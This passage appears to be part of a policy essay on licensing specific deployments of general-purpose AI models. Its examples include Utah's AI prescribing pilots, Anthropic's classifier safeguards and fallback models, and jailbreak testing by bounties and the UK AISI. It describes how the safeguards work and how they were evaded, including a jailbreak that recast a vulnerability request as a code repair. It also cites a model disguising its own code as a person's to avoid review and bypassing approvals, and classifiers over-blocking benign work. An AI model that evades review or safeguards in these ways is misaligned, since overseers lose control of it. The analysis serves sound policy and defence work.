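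The comparison with cars is limited because a car can detect snow, but software can't reliably detect when a free-text note contains something outside the tested range. For example, a doctor's note might mention in passing that the patient has been taking a relative's blood thinner, while the official drug list looks complete but omits it. Applicants can reduce this problem by using fixed fields wherever possible, but doing so makes less use of general-purpose models' ability to read messy notes.

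The declaration should also state the scale of use. If one draft in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a hospital that produces 100 drafts a day will have one such error about every three months. A national service that produces a million drafts a day will have 100 errors daily, too many for one doctor to have time to think about each.

### Autonomy and human checks

The declaration must also specify how much the system may do without a person's decision. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical AI. At the first level, the system only supplies information, and at the second it gives advice. At the third, it prepares an action, such as an order ready to send, that a person must authorise in each case. At the fourth, it carries out actions within set bounds without authorisation for each case, and at the fifth it manages care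 adaptively. Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. The prescribing assistant might look up drug interactions at the first level and prepare prescriptions at the third. Liu and Liu propose recording these permissions and the operating conditions in a written "automation scope of practice", and withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail.

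The third level depends on a person who really checks the output, and Utah's draft bill is unusually specific about what that requires. Nonalgorithmic reports that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it wouldn't count as meaningful review. A check by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information wouldn't count either.

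Even a clinician with enough time may have reasons to agree with the AI. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when the case involved no AI. Doctors who expect jurors to react this way may hesitate to overrule an AI, and a licence that relies on doctors' signatures should take that into account.

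A declaration for the prescribing assistant might therefore use the wording in the right column instead of the loose wording in the middle column. The figures are invented.

| Part | Too loose | Precise enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support prescribing | Draft prescriptions for high blood pressure in adults who are not pregnant |
| Users | Clinical staff | Doctors at four named hospitals, each with a personal login |
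| Inputs | Patient data | Age, diagnoses, current drugs, allergies and a kidney test from the past 90 days |
| Tools and permissions | Access to hospital systems | Read the record and a list of 30 drugs, save drafts, no link to the pharmacy |
| Autonomy | Works alongside doctors | Prepares drafts, and sends nothing until a doctor signs |
| Scale | Hospital-wide | At most 400 drafts a day |
| Human checks | Doctors stay in control | The treating doctor sees the draft and the data behind it, and reviews at most ten an hour |
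| Stopping | Stop if unsafe | Suspend after one serious injury, or if doctors correct more than 8% of a week's doses |

An inspector with the hospital's logs could check nearly every entry on the right. The applicant would also have to explain how it will keep the system within these limits, which is a separate engineering problem.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state has outside experts review a proposal before it signs such an agreement, and the applicant supplies a demonstration version that officials can try to break. The agreement temporarily waives particular state rules. It is not a general licence to run a model, but it works much like a deployment licence because the waiver covers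 only what the company declared.

*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a contract between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's professional licensing division and Nolla. The waiver lasts twelve months and applies to Nolla's services "solely as outlined in the Proposal", which is part of the contract. All three parties must sign any change to the proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

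The pilot covers only acne in adults and excludes severe cases, which keeps the system away from diseases where a wrong prescription could quickly be fatal. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. When no doctor sees the case first, deciding whether a patient has mild acne, severe acne or another condition that resembles it depends on the system and the patient's answers. A misdiagnosis can therefore also be a mistake about whether the pilot covers the case.

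The restriction on drugs is stronger. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. If ordinary software enforces that list, the model can't prescribe an opioid, or isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects, even if it makes a serious error. It can still pick the wrong item from the list, or give a cream to someone who needs a pill. Some creams also carry risks. Pregnant women should not use the acne treatment tazarotene, for example, so a safe choice can depend on whether a patient knows she is pregnant and mentions it.

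Human review loosens in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company's description, reports that two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Published accounts differ on how often these reviews happen. ABC News reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

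Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. Later review can only shorten how long a patient uses the wrong cream, though it still finds errors that the company can correct for other patients. In Liu and Liu's terms, the system moves from the third level to the fourth once it passes the first stage, even though its purpose and list of drugs stay the same.

Random sampling can measure how often common errors occur, but it often misses rare ones. If the service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 would miss all five about 59% of the time. The rule about side effects helps if patients notice and report them, but a patient whose rash was misdiagnosed as acne may stop using the app without reporting anything.

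To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. However, 100 prescriptions are too few to test the agreement target precisely. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the target about 21% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 92% would meet it about 18% of the time. Similarly, if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. That is probably tolerable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious reactions, but the same design would be reckless for blood thinners.

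Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's review. The pilot's limits also don't affect what the underlying model can do elsewhere. If it is a general-purpose model, the short list of creams restricts only Nolla's patients.

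### Declarations that exclude nothing

Applicants have an incentive to write broad declarations. A hospital supplier that declares "assisting health professionals with clinical and administrative tasks" needs one licence instead of perhaps thirty, and almost no use by hospital staff would break its terms. If regulators accept such wording, they have in effect licensed the general-purpose model for anyone with a hospital login.

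The regulator can detect this by asking the applicant for twenty realistic requests that fall just outside the declaration. The supplier in this example would struggle to produce them. The regulator can also compare the declaration with the test evidence and license only the range that the tests covered. A supplier that tested its system on blood-pressure drugs for adults would get a licence for that use and could apply again to cover children.

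Another Utah pilot, run by a company called Doctronic, illustrates the choice between listing what is allowed and listing what isn't. It lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes its scope as routine, low-risk drugs for chronic conditions, with exclusions for controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention disorders and injections. Exclusions are useful for clarity, but if they alone defined the scope, a risky new type of pill would be permitted until somebody thought to ban it. With an approved list like Nolla's, anything new is excluded until somebody adds it.

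Doctronic's plan for human checks is more careful in one way. Clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system may renew drugs in that class on its own. Good results with cholesterol pills therefore don't count as evidence about thyroid hormones. A broad declaration may be acceptable if permission expands one tested part at a time.

A declaration can also be too precise. The security firm's tool would be of little use if its licence listed every scan it could run, because attackers constantly invent new methods. It makes more sense for that licence to specify the targets and staff, require each network owner's permission, and leave the choice of methods fairly open.

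### Use outside the declaration

The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. For example, the FDA has approved spironolactone for high blood pressure and heart failure, but dermatologists often prescribe it for acne in women. The law mainly restricts the manufacturer, which generally may not promote the unapproved use.

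There are good reasons to tolerate off-label prescribing. Companies seldom pay for trials in children or in people with rare diseases, so a strict rule against it would leave many patients without treatment. The prescriber is also a trained professional who has examined the patient and can lose their licence for carelessness.

These reasons apply only partly to AI. Some uses outside the declared one endanger nobody, such as a doctor asking the prescribing assistant to tidy up a letter. But a tired doctor who asks it for a child's chemotherapy dose, which is also outside the declared use, may get a fluent answer that nobody has tested. Pupils and patients don't have a doctor's training to catch such errors. A general-purpose model also has a much wider range of unapproved uses than a pill does, because it will attempt almost any typed request.

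Unlike drug companies, operators can see how people use their product. Under the FDA's rule, a company's knowledge that doctors use its product in an unapproved way doesn't by itself prove that the company intends that use. This is reasonable for a manufacturer that hears about prescriptions second-hand. But an AI operator may hold a log of every request, so a licence could require it to count requests outside the declared use and, when they pass some level, to block them or apply for an amendment. The hospital might discover that a fifth of requests are for help with letters, which would be easy to license. If it also found that doctors keep asking about children because no approved tool exists, the regulator would learn what use the next application should cover.

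### When an update outdates the tests

A declaration and its test results describe a system at one moment, but developers replace their models frequently. A new version may be better on average but worse at something the licence depends on, such as detecting that a record lacks a kidney test. Changes to the operator's instructions or filters can have the same effect, even if the weights stay the same.

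The review workload grows quickly with the number of licensed uses and model updates. If a regulator has licensed 500 uses of one model and the developer updates it four times a year, reviewing every use after every update means 2,000 reviews a year. If each review takes one examiner ten working days, the regulator needs about 90 full-time examiners for that model alone, not counting work on new applications.

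Operators could avoid some of this by staying on the version that the regulator tested. But developers eventually withdraw old versions, and an old version keeps any faults people have since found in it. The operator also has to know which version it has. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah's draft bill would make hospitals record the version of every AI tool and, before deploying a predictive tool, obtain information about how it was built and how it performs. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose that information.

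The FDA has a more promising method, called a predetermined change control plan. Since 2022, the law has let a device maker ask the agency to approve certain future changes together with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their effects. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new scanners, provided that the reader still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test. If the company follows the plan, it can release the update without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended use. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the original one.

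Planned changes are harder to describe for a general-purpose model. The maker of the scan reader decides what to change, but the hospital's supplier may receive an entirely new model from another company and know little about what changed. The supplier's plan could specify a test instead of the changes. Each new version would have to draft safe prescriptions for 2,000 past cases before any doctor used it, and the regulator would replace some of the cases each time so that developers could not train on them.

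If 90% of the updates passed such tests, the regulator would have 200 reviews left instead of 2,000. But neither the dosing cases nor the school's maths questions would reveal that a new version had become much better at breaking into the records system. The regulator would have to check the model itself for new abilities of that kind. It could do this once per update, four times a year, and apply the result to all 500 licences.

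## Enforcing the limits around an unchanged model

Declaring a use does not change the model's weights. The model behind the prescribing assistant can still write poetry and find bugs in software. The operator should put the licence's limits into the model's standing instructions, but models follow instructions imperfectly, and users can sometimes persuade them to ignore those instructions. The applicant therefore also needs controls outside the model.

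### Logins, tools and permissions

The simplest control is to restrict who can use the model. The hospital can tie each account to its staff register, ask for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, and close the account when a doctor leaves. These checks show that the account belongs to a doctor, but somebody else may be using it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved business customers' stolen login details, which are hard to detect without monitoring how people use the accounts.

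An operator can enforce a limit on users only if it can check the relevant fact about them. When a US government directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, the company blocked everyone from using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A licence that admits only doctors or enrolled pupils should therefore specify how the operator will check that users qualify.

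Ordinary software can enforce limits on tools. In the running example, the function that saves a draft prescription can accept only the codes of the 30 approved drugs. The security firm can send its tool's traffic through a gateway that drops anything addressed to a network whose owner hasn't agreed to a test. Neither control depends on interpreting anyone's intent, so engineers can test both much as they test other software.

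The model must not be able to change these controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of a model released that June, describes a case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, reports that the next version could still sometimes bypass approvals. The security firm's gateway should therefore run on a separate machine that the model cannot log in to.

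Permissions restrict a model's actions but do little to limit what it writes. A doctor who asks the model about a child's chemotherapy can get an answer even if the software would not save the prescription.

### Classifiers and a weaker model in reserve

Operators control open-ended text with safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. In the best-documented example, Anthropic released one new model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its outputs). If a classifier detects a restricted request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity safeguards and gave access only to a small group of organisations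 that defend important software.

The cybersecurity check has two stages, according to the system card. As the model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by checking these numbers for suspicious patterns. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, trained on examples of harmful exchanges, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's engineers added examples of attacks generated by the company's automated testers, and gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

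The fallback to a weaker model is automatic in the company's apps. Software developers who connect to the model directly can choose to use it, but by default the request is blocked and they receive a reason.

The weaker model is much less useful to an attacker. In one of Anthropic's tests, with safeguards off, the models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* states that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, which is a little too strong given that second figure. (The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences, so both figures probably overstate what the models could do to an ordinary user's computer.)

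Rerouting causes a problem for a deployment licence that it doesn't for a chatbot, because the regulator tested the prescribing assistant with one particular model. If a classifier mistakes a doctor's question about an overdose for a dangerous chemistry request, a different model drafts the answer. Most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 were at first rerouted, so an assistant built on it in June might have run largely on Opus 4.8. The licence should either name the fallback model and require the same tests for it, or require the assistant to stop and leave the case to the doctor.

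### Where the classifiers draw the line

Many cybersecurity requests are dual use, meaning they could help an attacker or a defender. After Fable 5 became available again in July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
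| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until the company can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

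Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the third row, along with some in the fourth, a safety margin. A classifier can block only requests that look clearly dangerous, or everything that doesn't look clearly safe. The second setting misses fewer attacks but stops more ordinary work. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A large margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the line may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

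Anthropic has changed what the safeguards block several times since. In June, after researchers at Amazon reported one way past them, the company trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It has loosened the limits on biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could have it sooner. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked outside experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, fallbacks to a weaker model on biology queries dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 became more useful for reading lab results and for clinical work,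 but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design queries to the weaker model.

In September, Anthropic reported that users of its coding tool had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the public version look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The figure therefore doesn't show that the classifier became 60% better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

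Blocking harmless work also has a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. That pressure gives a developer a reason to shrink the safety margin. If a licence depends on the margin, the operator should need the regulator's agreement before changing it.

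### The tests before launch

Testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unblock most or all dangerous cybersecurity tasks. A method that works on only one task is less worrying, because an attack usually takes several steps. According to the launch announcement, an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

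The details in the system card make the result a bit weaker than it sounds. In the public part of the bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, people made about 100,000 attempts to attack Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic estimated that this represented around 1,000 hours of effort. The attacks succeeded on two individual tasks, both fairly simple. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind a conversation after a block.

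Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind to earlier turns and had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete an offensive task. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards and on 5% with Fable 5. That is a large improvement, although the tasks were mostly short and simple.

Several other organisations tested the safeguards, mostly on the modified Opus 4.8. The testing firm 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get it to make ransomware and failed. ALICE, another testing firm, found that the safeguards sometimes blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the set tasks. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting a method developed against an earlier version of the safeguards.

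The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful questions. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when the model went on sale. AISI warned that its testing time had been short and that the hours spent did not show how the safeguards compared with those of other models.

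AISI's findings probably deserve more weight than the bounty's, because a skilled team made progress against the real system in days. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. That may be reasonable for a company that monitors its own service around the clock. However, a regulator granting a twelve-month licence would be relying more on the operator's ability to repair the safeguards than on the safeguards it had tested.

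### Small error rates and large numbers

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its classifiers catch 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly block 4% of the benign ones. They would catch 99 malicious sessions and block about 400,000 benign ones. These rates are hypothetical but plausible. In one set of 410 attempts at exploit writing, with nobody trying to evade detection, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407. Anthropic also reported that fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback.

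With the invented rates, one malicious session gets through and about 400,000 benign sessions go to the weaker model. Only 99 of the roughly 400,100 flagged sessions are malicious, or about one in 4,000. An operator who banned every flagged user would be wrong almost every time. Staff would need about 33,000 hours to spend five minutes checking each flag. Quietly giving the user a weaker model is a much more proportionate response to such weak evidence, which is a good argument for fallback over refusal.

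A smaller safety margin might wrongly block 2% of benign sessions and catch 98% of malicious ones, so about 200,000 benign sessions would be downgraded and two malicious ones would get through. The larger margin therefore stops one more malicious session for every 200,000 additional downgrades. This is probably justified if the session would have helped someone make a pandemic virus, but not if it would have helped someone deface a small shop's website, so the same margin is unlikely to suit every topic.

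The example also treats each session as independent, which makes the classifier look more effective than it is. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak will do better than that. To stop repeated attempts, the operator has to notice them and close the accounts.

The 95% figure is an average over all sessions, including routine ones such as help with a spreadsheet. A virologist who used Fable 5 at launch could have encountered the fallback in nearly every session.

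### Access for people the operator has vetted

A classifier is nearly useless for some users. Almost everything the security firm does is an attack carried out with the system owner's permission. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Usually, neither a classifier nor the model can verify these.

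Developers handle this with trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that are blocked for everyone else. Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had started in April for defenders of critical software. The company also planned a programme for biologists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. By September, working with the US government, it had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November version is still divided into public and restricted forms, and that the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes have recently expanded.

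OpenAI similarly limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before granting access, its staff consider factors including the applicant's biosafety and security controls. This is sensible, since a well-run laboratory already controls who can handle dangerous samples. But trusting an institution means trusting everyone who can use its account, so an institution with 200 researchers still needs individual logins and someone to check them.

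Trusted access also leaves a private company to decide which scientists and defenders may use the strongest tools. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards also restricted work on building frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress, a concern close to Howard's fear that insiders would keep the full model for themselves. A public licensing body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals. It might still favour large institutions, which can document their controls more easily than a two-person laboratory.

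Vetting alone doesn't limit what a trusted user does. A bank's security team with access to Mythos 5 can ask it for poetry, or use it against a competitor's network unless another control prevents it. The security firm's licence would therefore need both staff vetting and the gateway that restricts targets.

### Logs and later review

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, because a person can spread an attack over several sessions and accounts so that each part looks routine. Anthropic therefore announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on this data and to record every time a person looked at it.

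Many customers in regulated industries found the 30-day rule difficult because they have strict rules on who may see legal papers or drug safety reports. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that it would phase in from the autumn. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins, but the alerts go to the customer's own staff for review. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Until the new system is available, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, which presumably gives up some of the checks across sessions that the 30-day rule was meant to allow.

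This arrangement would suit the hospital, whose logs contain patients' medical details. The drawback for a regulator is that the licence holder would keep the evidence of its own breaches and decide which alerts matter. A licence could require the hospital to report how many alerts it received and how it resolved them, and let inspectors check a sample against the original records. It should probably also require the hospital to store its logs for more than 30 days, because harm from a wrong dose may take months to appear.

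### Changing the model itself

A developer could instead try to produce a model that lacks the unwanted abilities. One way is to train it further on examples of the declared use and of politely declining everything else. This changes what the model tends to do but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests but still considered classifiers necessary.

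Machine unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it does. They applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of those facts, and then asked about the others. The retrained models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts when the facts had been learned in the main stage of training. The methods seem to have made the facts harder to access without erasing them.

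Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than modifying a model after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents relevant to biological weapons. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning this kind of material after further training on as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models modified after training, and the filtering did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so filtering gives less protection when the model has a search engine. These models had about 7 billion weights, which is small compared with leading systems.

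A more capable model may also use ordinary biology to work out what the filter removed, so removing every document about a task may not remove the ability. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though the company hadn't explicitly trained them for this task.

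This result also counts against using a small dedicated model for each job, since the specialised models did worse at the tasks they were built for. Still, a dedicated model is often good enough and is far easier to bound. A general model can help make one. In a genomics project, Mythos 5 designed and trained a small model that recognises cells with the same role in different animal species. The small model outperformed a recently published model 100 times its size. A regulator could license the small model for that one task, while the general model remained subject to whatever rules apply to its developer.

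For most applicants, controls around the model are more practical. An operator can replace a faulty classifier in weeks without retraining the model. But these controls work only while the operator runs the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the controls, whereas knowledge that was never in the weights is missing from every copy.

### Excluded topics and permitted tasks

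Fable 5 is a general service with some broad exclusions. A user can ask it to plan a wedding, write a tax program or explain a contract, and the classifiers are triggered only when a request resembles a listed topic. They don't cover every harm near those topics. The cybersecurity classifiers, for example, don't cover ordinary fraud and scams, although other safeguards may catch some of these. A deployment licence needs the opposite default, in which the system refuses everything outside the declared use.

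The prescribing assistant could do much of this without a classifier. The doctor would choose a patient from a list instead of typing into an empty box, and ordinary software would collect the approved parts of the record and stop if the kidney test was missing. The model would fill in a form with a drug code, a dose and a short explanation. The software would then check the drug against the list of 30 and the dose against a safe range before the doctor saw the draft. The doctor would have no place to enter a request for a poem or for a child's chemotherapy dose.

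If the hospital also wants a text box where doctors can type questions, it can use a classifier that checks whether each question belongs to the declared task. This is often easier than detecting attackers, because requests outside the task are common. Suppose doctors type 1,000 questions a week, 200 of them outside the declared use, and the classifier blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It blocks 190 questions correctly and 16 by mistake, so about 92% of its blocks are right, compared with one in 4,000 in the earlier example. The ten questions it misses are mostly requests for help with letters.

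Restricting a general model to a list of permitted tasks removes much of its appeal, and it suits some deployments better than others. A tutor has to hold a conversation with pupils, who ask things that no syllabus anticipates. The security firm needs the abilities that Fable 5 blocks, so its licence would restrict who uses the model and on which targets more than the methods they use. A permitted task can also serve a bad purpose. A network scan looks the same whether the firm's employee plans to report the weaknesses to the client or sell them.

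## Misuse inside and across licensed deployments

An employee of the security firm who sells a client's weaknesses breaks the licence without bypassing any technical controls. Someone with a stolen login can also misuse the model, as can an outsider with a jailbreak. A declared use restrains people who intend to keep to it, but it does not change the model's weights. Critics can therefore object that deployment licences fail to stop the people most intent on misuse. A regulator may approve 500 narrow uses of one model, but every deployment runs on a model with the same dangerous abilities, and a criminal needs to break into only one to reach them.

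### The weakest safeguard

This objection is about the worst case, so it holds even if the average licence works well. Suppose each of the 500 deployments has its own safeguards and a 1% chance, in any year, that somebody finds a serious way past them. Each application looks good on its own, but if the failures are independent, the regulator should expect about five breaches a year, and the chance of a year without any is under 1%. One shared classifier in front of all 500 would make a breach in any given year much less likely, but a method that gets past it might work in every deployment.

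The risk of misuse depends a lot on how freely people can talk to the model, so the weakest safeguard may be in a deployment that seems harmless. The school's tutor has to hold open conversations, thousands of pupils have accounts, and the underlying model has the same knowledge of chemistry as in any other deployment. The prescribing assistant gives a jailbreaker much less opportunity if doctors fill in a form and cannot type their own requests. A regulator who sets safeguards only by how sensitive the declared use is would demand more of the security firm than of the school, because teaching fractions is harmless, and would probably ask too little of the tutor.

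A person can also split a harmful project among several permitted services, so that no single request looks alarming. Every operator might follow its licence and have nothing suspicious in its logs. A developer that sees all the traffic to its model has some chance of noticing, but it has none if the services run on different companies' models.

Safeguards differ a lot between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, whereas the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

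Safeguards still differed between models in November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon.

### The uplift reply

The usual reply is that a breach matters only as far as it gives the attacker uplift, meaning help they couldn't get elsewhere. If a criminal could get the same answer from a search engine or a freely downloadable model, they gain nothing by breaking into the school tutor, so closing it protects nobody.

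The reply is right in principle, but it requires a baseline, and people disagree about which one to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, called this an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The baseline could be the internet alone, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), or every commercial model, including those an attacker would have to jailbreak first.

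Open-weight models at least comply with harmful requests more often than closed models do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests with 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the two with the lowest rates less than 1%. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers, and a model that readily writes attack code provides little uplift if the code doesn't work.

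OpenAI tested the abilities of its gpt-oss models more directly before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This is a better way to set a baseline because it measures what a determined attacker could achieve by retraining a model.

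The reply has a serious weakness even with a good baseline. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other four offer, yet criminals are much better equipped than a month earlier. A regulator who accepts the reply from each company separately will never find anyone responsible for the increase in what criminals can do.

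The objection and the reply agree that a model's safeguards matter most for the abilities that weaker models lack. If an attacker can break a weaker model for $300, strong safeguards on a better one do little to protect the abilities the two models share. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak had reached abilities that weaker models lacked.

### Eighteen days in June

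On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few vetted defenders. The next day, a well-known jailbreaker claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's controls. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

A report by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the report through a review by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to read it. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known weaknesses. The model refused to examine the code for security problems, but it did much of the same work when they reworded the request as an ordinary repair job. Defenders need those repairs, which can also show attackers where the weaknesses are. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code showing how to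 exploit a weakness.

The report reached the government, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly called the White House. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says Anthropic brushed off the concerns. But a source close to Anthropic says officials gave no details at first and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

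On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

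Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

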